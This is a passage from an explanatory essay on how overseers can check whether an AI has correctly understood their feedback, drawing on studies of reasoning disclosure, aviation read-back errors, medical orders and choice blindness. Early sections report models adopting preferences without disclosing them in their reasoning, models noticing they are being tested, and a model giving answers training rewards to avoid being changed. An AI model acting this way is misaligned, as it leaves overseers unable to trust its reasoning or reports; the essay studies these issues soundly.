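Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer might look there to see which inferred preference the model is acting on. Gema and colleagues designed their study mainly to test whether this works. They presented the same preference either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails from which the model could infer it. They also varied whether the text appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which an assistant might use to look something up in its memory. One automated judge read only the reasoning and noted whether it contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer. Another read only the answer and noted which side it took.

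The share of responses that adopt a preference without disclosing it is

undisclosed = F × (1 − D)

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and D is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision to do so. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those disclose it, the result is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all responses.

All 15 models disclosed the decision less often when the preference came from a tool rather than the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when the text stated it. The difference in D between user messages and tool results ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. When a tool returned raw material, DeepSeek V4 Pro at its lower reasoning setting followed the preference without disclosing it in about a quarter of responses. An assistant is in a similar situation when it looks up an old complaint and works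 out what the user meant.

Telling the models to name their sources and explain how each one shaped the answer narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven models but widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. A second AI, which monitored the transcripts for tailored answers, ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one a little over 70% of the time. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer raised this by at most two percentage points.

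Reasoning that doesn't mention a preference is poor evidence that the preference had no effect. But these results don't show that the models were hiding anything. The questions may have been easy enough to answer without reasoning about the user, and the judges could have missed unusual wording, although a second judge from another company found the same overall pattern. Some tailoring is also welcome, such as giving a beginner a simpler explanation.

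A model's behavior in training can also be misleading. A model that believes one answer is right may give a different one that it knows training rewards, either because training has reinforced such answers or because it reasons that complying will keep training from changing it. In both cases, the answer doesn't reflect what the model believes, so an overseer shouldn't check an AI's account only against what the AI did in training.

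### Testing the account on new cases

A more practical check is to have the AI predict its answers and then compare those predictions with what it does. The overseer chooses cases that the AI hasn't seen and where the plausible lessons lead to different answers. The AI records its predicted verdict for each case, a form of restatement used earlier. It then answers the same questions in fresh conversations, where it can't see its predictions. For the question about mould, an overseer who wants the instructions first would choose draft A. The check then has four main outcomes.

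| Draft the AI predicts the overseer will choose | Kind of draft it later writes | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | The account and the behaviour are both right in this case |
| A | C | The AI can state the preference but doesn't act on it |
| C | C | The account is faithful, and the lesson is wrong |
| C | A | The behaviour is right, and the account is wrong |

The second outcome is the most dangerous because an overseer who heard only the prediction would be satisfied. The third is the easiest to deal with because the AI has stated its mistake.

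Models can be fairly good at predicting their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to do this predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same data could, and that their predictions changed when their behaviour did. As Plunkett and colleagues note, a model might do this by silently working out its answer and reporting the relevant part. This is enough for comparing predictions with behaviour, but it means a model can predict itself correctly without knowing why it behaves as it does.

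The overseer can test the reason an AI gives by showing the restatement to another person or model and asking them to predict what the AI will do. Findeis and colleagues test their constitutions this way, except that they predict people's choices rather than an AI's. If the restatement doesn't improve the predictions, the overseer learns nothing useful about the AI from it.

People's approval of an account can't replace such a test. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) inferred people's preferences from 20 choices and expressed them on named scales, such as how much emotional depth someone wants in a film. After each choice, some participants could confirm or remove the system's inferences. For moral dilemmas, using these corrections made predictions of other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate. For films, the corrections made no significant difference to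 accuracy, but participants still clearly preferred the summaries that used them.

A handful of successful predictions doesn't prove much. If an account is wrong in a share p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases all fail to reveal it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the AI's account is wrong 30% of the time, the overseer needs to check nine random cases to bring the chance of seeing no errors below 5%. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the overseer needs to check 29. Random cases are unlikely to include rare but serious exceptions, such as relighting a gas boiler, so the overseer has to add those deliberately.

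The cases should look like ordinary requests, because models sometimes notice that they are being tested. In one condition that Gema and colleagues studied, Kimi K2.6 showed signs of noticing in 14.1% of its responses. An overseer could avoid the problem by using real requests that arrive after the AI has made its predictions, but it is better to test how the AI handles questions about bleach before a user asks one.

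## How well does read-back work in aviation and medicine?

A faithful restatement helps only if the overseer compares it with what they meant and notices any difference. Pilots and air traffic controllers routinely make this kind of comparison, and researchers have counted how often it fails. The controller gives an instruction, such as "turn left heading two one zero", and the pilot repeats it (the read-back). The controller then listens to the read-back and corrects any errors (the hearback). A controller who lets a wrong read-back pass has made a hearback error.

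A misheard number can put two aircraft at the same height, and a pilot's "roger" doesn't tell the controller which number the pilot heard. US rules therefore require controllers to ensure that pilots' read-backs are correct, and to obtain a read-back of any instruction to stop short of a runway (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017, *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*). Hospitals, where staff pass on test results and drug orders by voice, have borrowed read-back from aviation.

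### Errors on tape

*An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers 48 hours of tape from eight US approach-control facilities, which direct aircraft arriving at and leaving airports. The tapes contained 13,089 transmissions from controllers to pilots, of which 9,409 gave instructions or other information that mattered to the flight. Pilots read back 60% of these messages in full and 26% in part. For the rest, they said "roger", asked a question or did not reply.

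Only about 1% of the read-backs (81) contained an error, but controllers failed to correct 32 of these, or 40%. In one case, a controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to a speed of 210. The pilot read back 210 as the heading and 310 as the speed, and the controller missed the swap.

Controllers let 16 of 29 wrong headings pass, but only 3 of 14 wrong altitudes. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that wrong altitudes and radio frequencies may be easier to catch because controllers assign the same values over and over.

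Longer messages generally produced more errors.

| Pieces of information in the message | Wrong read-backs | Share of read-backs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 12 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 13 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 14 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 17 | 3.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 7 or more | 7 | 1.7% |

The rise is uneven, and the figure for six pieces is based on only two errors. Still, messages with four or more pieces accounted for about a quarter of the read-backs and half of the errors.

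The tapes can't show a misunderstanding when the reply is just "roger", so the true error rate may be higher than 1%. A correct read-back also doesn't guarantee the right action. One pilot read back the correct radio frequency, dialled a different one, and had to call back to ask for it again.

### Why a later study found so many more errors

Chen and colleagues at MITRE, a research organisation that advises the US aviation authority, also cite a study with much worse results, in which pilots got 6% of read-backs wrong and controllers left 92% of the errors uncorrected. Their paper credits these figures to a 2009 report, but they come from an earlier report by the same researchers, *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006). The researchers studied about 50 hours of tape from five of the busiest US approach-control facilities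 and found 723 errors, of which controllers corrected 58.

Most of the gap in the pilots' error rate comes from what each study counted as an error. Suppose a controller says "turn left heading two one zero" and the pilot answers "two one zero". In the 1996 study this would be a partial read-back, since nothing in it is wrong. In the 2006 study it would be an error, because the pilot left out "heading". Almost two-thirds of the 723 errors were omissions. Under a more lenient rule that ignored many of these, Prinzo and colleagues got an error rate of 1.3%, close to the earlier figure.

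| Error in the 2006 study | Number | Corrected by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Something missing | 461 | 8 |
| Something replaced with something else | 243 | 46 |
| Items in the wrong order | 19 | 4 |

Omissions, which controllers hardly ever corrected, also explain part of the 92%, but not all of it. In 128 cases the pilot gave a wrong number, which is an error by any definition, and controllers corrected only 38 of them. That left 70% uncorrected, compared with 40% for all errors in the 1996 study.

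Workload may account for some of the remaining difference. The 2006 tapes all came from busy periods, while half of the earlier ones came from periods of moderate traffic. The setting also seems to matter. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) reports that controllers corrected 89% of wrong read-backs from aircraft flying between airports, but only 50% of those on the ground frequencies.

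Some controllers may also have noticed an error but left it uncorrected, since they can see on radar whether an aircraft is doing what they wanted. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, suggest that controllers may correct only errors that could affect safety or the flow of traffic. That would make sense, because a strict count includes many trivial errors. In their recordings of aircraft between airports, 71% of pilots' responses were faulty if omissions counted, but only 4% contained something wrong. Because recordings can't show whether a controller noticed an error but stayed silent, neither 40% nor 92% is a pure measure of attention.

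### Hearing what one expects

To find out why people miss errors, Cardosi and colleagues switched from tapes to 386 voluntary incident reports from pilots and controllers. In 47% of the errors they identified, the pilot read back an instruction wrongly and the controller didn't correct it. In another 25%, the pilot gave no read-back. These percentages don't show how common each failure is in ordinary traffic, because people mostly report errors that had consequences, and they report them from memory.

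Many reports describe someone hearing what they expected to hear. In one, a first officer asked to fly directly to a navigation beacon. The controller replied "unable", but the captain heard "when able". The first officer answered with only the flight number, so the controller had no chance to notice the mistake.

Controllers do this too. One was handling more than 17 aircraft when he told a pilot to turn left to heading 270. The pilot replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took this to mean a turn from heading 310 to heading 270, but the pilot was leaving an altitude of 31,000 feet for 27,000, and the aircraft came closer to another than the rules allow. The read-back contained the right number, but it could refer to either a heading or an altitude. If the pilot had said "descending to 270", the controller would have been much more likely to catch the error.

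More than 99% of read-backs are correct, so controllers have good reason to expect the next one to be correct too, which makes errors harder to catch. Controllers are also often planning their next transmission while they listen. Cardosi and colleagues think it would be futile to tell them to guard against either tendency.

### Missing one's own mistake

A read-back can also be accurate when the instruction itself was wrong. One controller meant to give a pilot a heading of 050 but said 200. The pilot read back 200, and the controller didn't notice. Another said "right" when he meant "left". A third cleared an aircraft to 24,000 feet but thought he had said 28,000. Cardosi and colleagues call this a "Hearback Type II" error and found 73 reports of it, including a few in which a pilot announced a plan that the controller should have recognised as a problem. Aircraft lost their required separation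 in about a third of the 73.

To catch this kind of mistake, the controller has to compare the read-back with what they meant to say, because it will match what they actually said. The incident study recommends checking the read-back against the controller's written notes on the flight, which helps unless the notes contain the same mistake. One controller who gave an aircraft the wrong altitude had also entered that altitude on the radar display.

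An AI that restates feedback can fail in the same way. Suppose the household-advice assistant's overseer wants the warnings moved below the instructions but hastily types "take the warnings off the top". The assistant replies, "I'll take the warnings off the top", and then deletes them. Because the reply repeats the overseer's words, the overseer would probably approve it at a glance. The assistant would do better to state a consequence, such as "So I won't mention the danger of mixing bleach with other cleaners." The overseer could then compare the restatement with what they wanted instead of with what they typed.

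### Differences that don't matter

Read-backs rarely match instructions word for word. Chen and colleagues examined 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at New York's Kennedy airport and found only three in which a controller corrected a difference between the read-back and the instruction. Pilots rearranged the items and regularly left out whether a turn was to the left or the right. They could acknowledge an instruction to contact the tower with little more than a goodbye. The controllers accepted these changes, in some cases probably because the airport's layout left only one sensible way to go.

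The three differences the controllers did correct were a wrong radio frequency, a wrong taxiway and a wrong runway. In the last case, the controller told a pilot to cross runway "three one left", and the pilot read back "one three left". The controller repeated the entire instruction, and the pilot made the same mistake. The pilot got it right only after the controller singled out the runway number.

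Most errors that controllers miss are also harmless. Chen and colleagues estimate that US airports have one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without permission) for every 163,000 hearback errors. The estimate is rough and assumes one wrong read-back an hour on each of two frequencies at about 500 control towers. But it suggests that an alarm for every difference between an instruction and its read-back would be a nuisance.

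Chen and colleagues propose a machine that would raise the alarm more selectively. Speech-recognition software would transcribe what the controller and the pilot say, and match each instruction to its read-back using the aircraft's call sign. It would then reduce each message to a command and its details, such as "cross" and "runway 31 left", and compare the two messages. If they differed, the machine would wait briefly and sound an alert only if the controller didn't correct the pilot.

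The researchers tried a simple version of the comparison on 220 recorded instructions to stop short of a runway. Pilots had read back 199 of them completely. The software flagged 19 of the 21 incomplete read-backs, but also 18 of the complete ones, so almost half of its alerts were false. Better speech recognition would fix only part of the problem, because even perfect recognition would trigger an alert on about 10% of read-backs, which Chen and colleagues considered too many. They suggest limiting alerts to differences that controllers wouldn't tolerate, that pilots don't usually produce, and that are objectively unsafe.

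Such a machine would be no help to the controller who said 200 instead of 050, since it would find a perfect match.

### Read-back in hospitals

The clearest medical evidence comes from laboratories that telephone urgent test results to hospital staff. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) reports a test at three healthcare organisations, where whoever took the call had to repeat the message. The callers caught and corrected 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%). Asking for the repetition and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error corrected. That is very little time if the error could have led to the wrong treatment. However, the study doesn't show how many errors the callers missed.

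Read-back may also help the person who does the repeating. In *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises*, Boyd, Cumin and colleagues (2014) staged 88 simulated emergencies in which nurses and assistants knew important facts about a patient and had to call in an anaesthetist who didn't know them. When the anaesthetist read a fact back, they were about eight times as likely to know it afterwards as when they made no reply. But the anaesthetists chose what to repeat, and they may have chosen facts they were already paying attention to, so the figure probably overstates the effect of read-back.

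In real emergencies, staff often skip the read-back. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (Ryan, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 spoken orders for badly injured patients at one US hospital. Someone audibly repeated 73.5% of the drug orders and 61.9% of the blood orders. The paper cites an earlier study in a children's hospital that found a rate of only 26%.

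Incomplete orders were a bigger problem. Ryan and colleagues considered a drug order complete if it gave the drug's name, the dose and the route, such as into a vein. Only 14.1% of drug orders met this standard, although 57.7% gave the name and dose, and staff can often guess the route. A complete blood order had to name the product and the blood type. None of the 21 blood orders named both, and about half named neither, as in "hang a unit of blood".

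A nurse who repeats "a unit of blood" has completed the loop without finding out which type the doctor wants. The hospital started the study because an incomplete order led staff to give O-positive blood to a young woman with O-negative blood, which can endanger a later pregnancy. Asking "O-negative?", a restricted offer, would have supplied the missing blood type. This goes beyond read-back because it proposes something the doctor didn't say.

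### What carries over to AI

Feedback to an AI is usually more like the medical order "hang a unit of blood" than an air traffic controller's "turn left heading two one zero". The controller's instruction is short and explicit, and everyone can check the read-back against the original, on tape if necessary. An overseer who has given an AI three thumbs-downs has to compare its restatement with an intention they may never have put into words. A machine can't make that comparison for them, because only the restatement exists as text.

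Read-back does carry over to explicit requests. In the earlier case where "after 2 pm" became "after lunch", both versions were in writing, so software could have flagged the difference. It would need a rule for which differences to ignore, as at Kennedy airport. A sensible rule might be to flag only those that could change the answer.

The aviation figures are a poor guide to how many misreadings an overseer would catch. Controllers are trained to listen for errors and gave the instruction only seconds earlier, yet in the 1996 study they corrected just 60% of wrong read-backs. But overseers can reread a written restatement and aren't directing a dozen aircraft at the same time. If an AI misreads feedback much more often than pilots misread instructions, its overseers may also be less inclined to assume each restatement is right.

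Some of the advice to pilots and controllers is easy to adapt for AI. Pilots should say "climbing to 230" instead of "roger, 230", so that the controller knows what the number refers to. An AI should say "I'll cut the warnings" instead of "I'll cut that". Cardosi and colleagues also advise a controller who changes a pilot's expected runway to emphasise the change, for example by saying the new runway twice. An AI would similarly start with whatever the overseer is least likely to expect. An assistant that has learned "leave out warnings" could truthfully say, "I'll get to the point faster, with fewer preliminaries and no safety warnings", but it should mention the safety warnings first.

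## Do overseers notice when an AI has misread them?

An overseer who reads "From now on I'll leave out the warnings" can object only if they notice that it isn't what they meant. Air traffic controllers failed to correct 40% of wrong read-backs in the 1996 study, but there seems to be no comparable figure for people checking an AI's restatement of their feedback. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers misreported people's choices to them, and from a study of how people check an AI's advice after it has asked them questions.

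### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time to choose and two quite different faces, they noticed no more than 27%. They explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. The researchers used the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice that a choice attributed to you is not the one you made.

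The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a doctoral thesis, describes a supermarket test in which shoppers picked their favourite of two jams or teas. The experimenters then secretly gave them the other one to taste or smell again. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) came closer to testing a restated rule. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. They then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse two of the statements, so that someone who wanted to forbid large-scale government surveillance of email now appeared to want to permit it. The participant read the altered statement aloud, and the experimenter summed up with "so you do agree that…?", which is a restricted offer, much like an AI's restatement.

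Participants noticed 41% of the reversals immediately, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. They noticed more when they held strong opinions, but still missed 31% of the reversals of answers they had placed at the end of the scale. Those who noticed blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end. An overseer who spots a wrong restatement might similarly assume that their own feedback was unclear, which would at least lead them to correct it.

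### Annotators and swapped answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on the kind of comparisons used to train reward models. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better AI answer from 20 pairs. Ten of these choices were each followed by a page that showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for reasons. Four of the ten pages showed the answer the person had rejected.

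Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people detected none. About 34 would have missed all four of their swaps even if everyone had the same 9% chance of detecting each one, so this result doesn't show that a few participants were much more alert than the rest.

One participant judged answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star. They chose an explanation involving Venus, then saw a swapped answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". Participants drew their reasons from the swapped answer in this way in 42 cases (21%). In 71 cases, their reasons were too vague to fit either answer in particular, such as "Good response. I like it."

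The other 69 cases are odder, because the reasons fitted the answer the person had originally chosen. Wu suggests that these participants had some implicit memory of their choice. They may also have written their reasons from memory and hardly looked at the page. An overseer could likewise remember what they meant, skim the AI's restatement and click "yes".

### Noticing without objecting

People may also notice an error and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by swapping eight of each person's choices. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps when they happened. When they were later shown all the pairs and asked which had involved a swap, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Only ten people reported the first swap when it happened, but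 31 identified it later.

Participants' pupils also widened, a common sign of surprise, when a swapped photograph appeared, even when the participant said nothing. Some of these people thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made an error. Others thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

This seriously challenges the usual interpretation of choice blindness, but it doesn't explain every unreported swap. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, more like those in the original study, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. The design also made swaps easy to suspect, since half of the choices participants had to explain were swapped.

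Wu also found that nine people who never objected to a swap had noticed the manipulation, because they described it in a questionnaire afterwards. He argues that whether silent annotators notice makes no difference to the training data, since the record is wrong either way. It matters for fixing the problem, though. In the five-link chain described earlier, noticing and objecting are separate links, and Wu's 9% covers both. If overseers don't notice, the restatement needs to be clearer, but if they notice and hesitate, they may just need an easy way to object, such as a "not quite" button.

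### How far the 9% applies to overseers

Wu's figure is probably too pessimistic for an overseer with a definite complaint. His participants judged unfamiliar text and often had weak preferences. They agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported more swaps when they were more confident in their choices. An overseer who has marked down three answers for burying the instructions should have a clearer idea of what they want than Wu's participants did.

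The page also showed only one answer, so to detect the swap, participants had to remember which of two passages they had preferred. Nobody had told them to look for errors, and the heading presented their choice as a fact, not a question. A restatement such as "I'll leave out the warnings" is easier to check because it describes a rule, and the overseer can consider whether they want it.

However, the kind of error may matter as much as the format. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which eyewitnesses missed 71–82% of the errors when a false record replaced the person they had picked with someone else from the line-up, but only 12–18% when it changed "none of these people" to an identification.

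Most misreadings of feedback resemble the case of the replaced suspect. "Leave out warnings" is another plausible complaint about the same three answers, not the opposite of "put the instructions first". The moral survey used outright reversals, so even its 41% may be too high for this kind of error.

Experts who know they are checking an AI do better than Wu's annotators, though not dramatically. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system that rates teaching videos. Its researchers planted errors in some of the AI's ratings and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Subtle misreadings of feedback are presumably also harder to catch than gross ones.

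### Letting a model do the checking

A developer could have a language model, rather than a person, check the record. Wu tested fifteen models, all older than today's leading ones. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. The experimenter then congratulated it on choosing the other answer and asked it to elaborate.

Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false report at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. In a variation, the models first gave only their choice, without reasons, so they had less of their own text to consult later. Four models then did significantly worse, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models did well in both versions, apparently by rereading the two answers.

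Most of the models were much worse at resisting pressure than at noticing that their choice had been misreported. When the experimenter reported the choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. So a model that reliably notices a false record may still give in to an AI that insists on its own interpretation of the feedback.

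### Errors that a reward model hides

If nobody catches a wrongly recorded preference, later tests may not reveal it either. Wu trained two small reward models on a widely used set of 160,800 comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of them. He measured the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, which shows how strongly a model has learned people's preferences. It took swaps in about 16% of the comparisons to halve the gap for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger one.

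The usual accuracy test barely registered the problem. For the smaller model, the share of new pairs ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of records swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30%. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. Swapping 10% of the records lowers A's share of wins to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A still wins comfortably, so the model ranks the pair correctly, but with a smaller lead.

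Swaps did more damage when they affected close pairs. With 30% of records swapped, the smaller model reversed 40% of its original verdicts when the swaps were in the closest pairs, compared with 23% when they were in the clearest ones. People are also likely to have weak preferences between close pairs, and so to miss a swap.

With half the records swapped, the labels contained no information about what people preferred. Wu trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each prompt. A reward model trained on the original labels scored those picks no higher than random ones. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with more candidates, so anyone watching them would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

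These results show that a developer shouldn't count on a reward model's accuracy score to reveal errors that people confirmed by mistake. They aren't evidence that choice blindness corrupts real training data, because annotation software normally saves the choice when the person clicks, before any later page could misreport it.

### Feeling understood

Questions from an AI can make people less careful about what it does next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as finding a flat or planning a trip. Each task had three firm requirements, which stayed on screen throughout. The assistant asked half the participants two clarifying questions about their preferences before it answered. Everyone received one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement.

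In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that suited their preference but would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
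| Named the fault when requesting changes | 38% | 30% |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The difference in naming the fault was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that answering questions made people worse at finding errors. But people who had answered questions spent less time reviewing and accepted more answers of both kinds. They also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't report trusting the assistant more.

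People who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. They also named the fault less often in the first case (23%, compared with 37%).

Zheng and colleagues suggest that a completed exchange makes a matter feel settled. Participants may also have liked those parts of the answer because they reflected preferences the participants had just expressed. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

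At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong kept it 90% of the time, about as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%).

The evidence about restatements is indirect, because the assistant asked for preferences but didn't restate them. A restatement such as "So you want to install the lock yourself?" might also make the user feel that the matter is settled, or it might prompt them to think again. If restatements do create that feeling, an overseer who has just confirmed "put the instructions first" may look less carefully at where the next answer puts its warnings.

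### What a "yes" is worth

How much an overseer's "yes" should reassure anyone depends on how often they would also say it to a wrong restatement. If m is the chance that the AI misread the feedback, c is the share of wrong restatements that overseers catch, and r is the share of right ones that they confirm, then

P(misread, given "yes") = m(1 − c) / [m(1 − c) + (1 − m)r]

Suppose an AI misreads feedback 20% of the time and restates its interpretation faithfully. Suppose also that overseers confirm 95% of its correct restatements and catch 60% of its wrong ones (c = 0.6). Out of 100 restatements, they would confirm 76 of the 80 correct ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. The chance that the AI has misread the feedback after a "yes" is therefore 8 in 84, or about 9.5%.

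| Wrong restatements caught | Chance of a misreading after a "yes" | Chance of a misreading after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 9%, as in Wu's experiment | 19% | 31% |
| 41%, as in the moral survey | 13% | 67% |
| 60%, as among the air traffic controllers | 9.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 5% | 80% |

At Wu's detection rate, asking for confirmation is almost useless. The overseer says "yes" 94 times in 100, and a "yes" lowers the chance of a misreading only from 20% to about 19%. A "no" is more informative, but even then the restatement is more likely to be right than wrong. At the other rates, a "no" is strong evidence of a misreading, but a "yes" still leaves too high a risk for something like warnings about bleach.

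By the same formula, if 20% of the assistant's answers were faulty, an answer that someone accepted unchanged would have a 13.8% chance of being faulty without clarifying questions and a 14.6% chance with them. With the questions, people accepted more faulty answers but also more correct ones, so acceptance was almost as informative. For faults in something the assistant had asked about, the chance rises to 16.5%.

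Asking the same overseer to confirm the same sentence again wouldn't improve these figures much, because they would probably miss the error again for the same reason.

### Making careless confirmation harder

Telling overseers to be careful takes little effort but doesn't seem to help much. Sagana and colleagues warned some of their 119 participants that identification procedures can go wrong. Those warned beforehand noticed false records sooner, but by the end of the study they hadn't noticed more of them than the other participants. The warning was deliberately vague, so a specific one might work better.

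Showing the original feedback beside the restatement should help with written comments, though a bare thumbs-down gives the overseer little to compare. If the screen shows "after 2 pm" next to "after lunch", the overseer doesn't have to remember what they typed. The finding that models did worse without their earlier reasoning offers some support for this, though models are a poor guide to human memory. But participants in the clarifying-questions study could see the requirements and still accepted many answers that violated them.

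Inattentive overseers are less likely to confirm a misreading if they have to choose between several readings. Instead of asking "Shall I leave out warnings?", the assistant could list "shorter answers", "no warnings", "instructions first" and "something else", without revealing its own guess. Suppose the starting risk of a misreading is the same 20%, 40% of overseers pay no attention, and the rest always answer correctly. If the inattentive ones say "yes" to everything, the chance of a misreading after a "yes" is 9%. If they instead choose at random among three readings, one of which is right, the chance of a misreading after a choice that matches the AI's guess is about 4%. However, listing the readings causes more false alarms, since inattentive overseers would contradict 27% of right guesses overall. The assistant should also shuffle the list, because careless people may choose the first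 option.

Research on visual search provides some evidence for having an assistant offer a choice of readings. People tend to miss things that are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that eliminated this tendency by having participants pick the item most like the target, instead of saying whether the target was there. In a follow-up by other researchers, participants picked the most similar item and then said whether it was the target, and the problem returned. An assistant that offers a choice of readings may therefore undo some of the benefit if it relies on a final "Is that right?" But searching for shapes on a screen is very different from interpreting one's own feedback.

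Planting known errors is a more established technique. Many countries require airports to insert fake weapons into some X-ray images of luggage, partly to keep screeners alert and partly to measure how well they do. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Overseers may likewise catch a smaller share of an AI's misreadings as the AI improves and misreadings become rarer.

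Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary screens contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all contained a T, and revealed it after each response, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, with no significant increase in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the extra screens worked by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone. They helped mainly with the kind of target they contained, so frequent practice on Ts helped students less in finding Os.

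The planted errors therefore have to resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that airports' fake threats sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. An overseer would easily catch "From now on I'll answer in Latin" but might still miss "I'll leave out the warnings". A better test would replace the AI's restatement with another lesson that fits the same feedback. The system would have to reveal the substitution immediately and never apply the false rule.

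Planted errors can also be used to estimate c in the formula. If an overseer catches 12 out of 20, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance of a misreading after a "yes" from that overseer would be between 5% and 14%. Responding to 20 planted errors is a lot to ask of someone using a household assistant, but not of an annotator who judges hundreds of answers a week.

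The most promising remedy may be to have the overseer choose a draft before seeing the AI's restatement or its predicted verdict. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) gives some reason to think this would work. The researchers had 88 people rate how likeable faces looked, then misreported some of the ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. But when the researchers revealed that some ratings were false and asked participants to recall their own, the participants gave the false rating in only 3% of cases. Many people who fail to object to a wrong report can evidently still give a better answer when asked directly.

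Predicting first takes more effort than clicking "yes". Zheng and colleagues cite research in which making people deliberate reduced their reliance on bad AI advice, but people liked those systems less. Effort matters even more where AI systems produce work faster than people can read it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, warn that the volume and speed of AI output push human reviewers to either approve it without checking or hand the review to more AI agents. Overseers in that position can't make a prediction for every restatement, but they could for the few where a wrong "yes" would be dangerous.

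## What if overseers are wrong about their own preferences?

An overseer who reads every restatement carefully can still give the wrong answer, because they check it against what they believe about themselves. Suppose another overseer of the household-advice assistant says that caution matters most to them, yet gives a thumbs-down to every answer that contains a warning. They may reject the accurate restatement "You mark down answers with warnings in them" because it makes them sound reckless, and they will probably agree with "You value careful answers", although none of their ratings supports it. If they do both, the assistant will discard the lesson that best predicts their ratings and write more warnings, which they will also mark down.

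Paying more attention doesn't prevent either mistake. The air traffic controller who said 200 instead of 050 at least had the right heading in mind, but this overseer could accept a wrong restatement however carefully they compared it with their intention.

An overseer who rejects an unflattering restatement of their preferences may be right, and nobody could correct an AI that put every objection down to vanity. For example, the warnings an overseer marked down might all have been long or come before the instructions. The overseer could then accept "You mark down answers with warnings in them" as a fact about their ratings but rightly reject the interpretation "You don't want warnings", since they may only dislike long or early ones.

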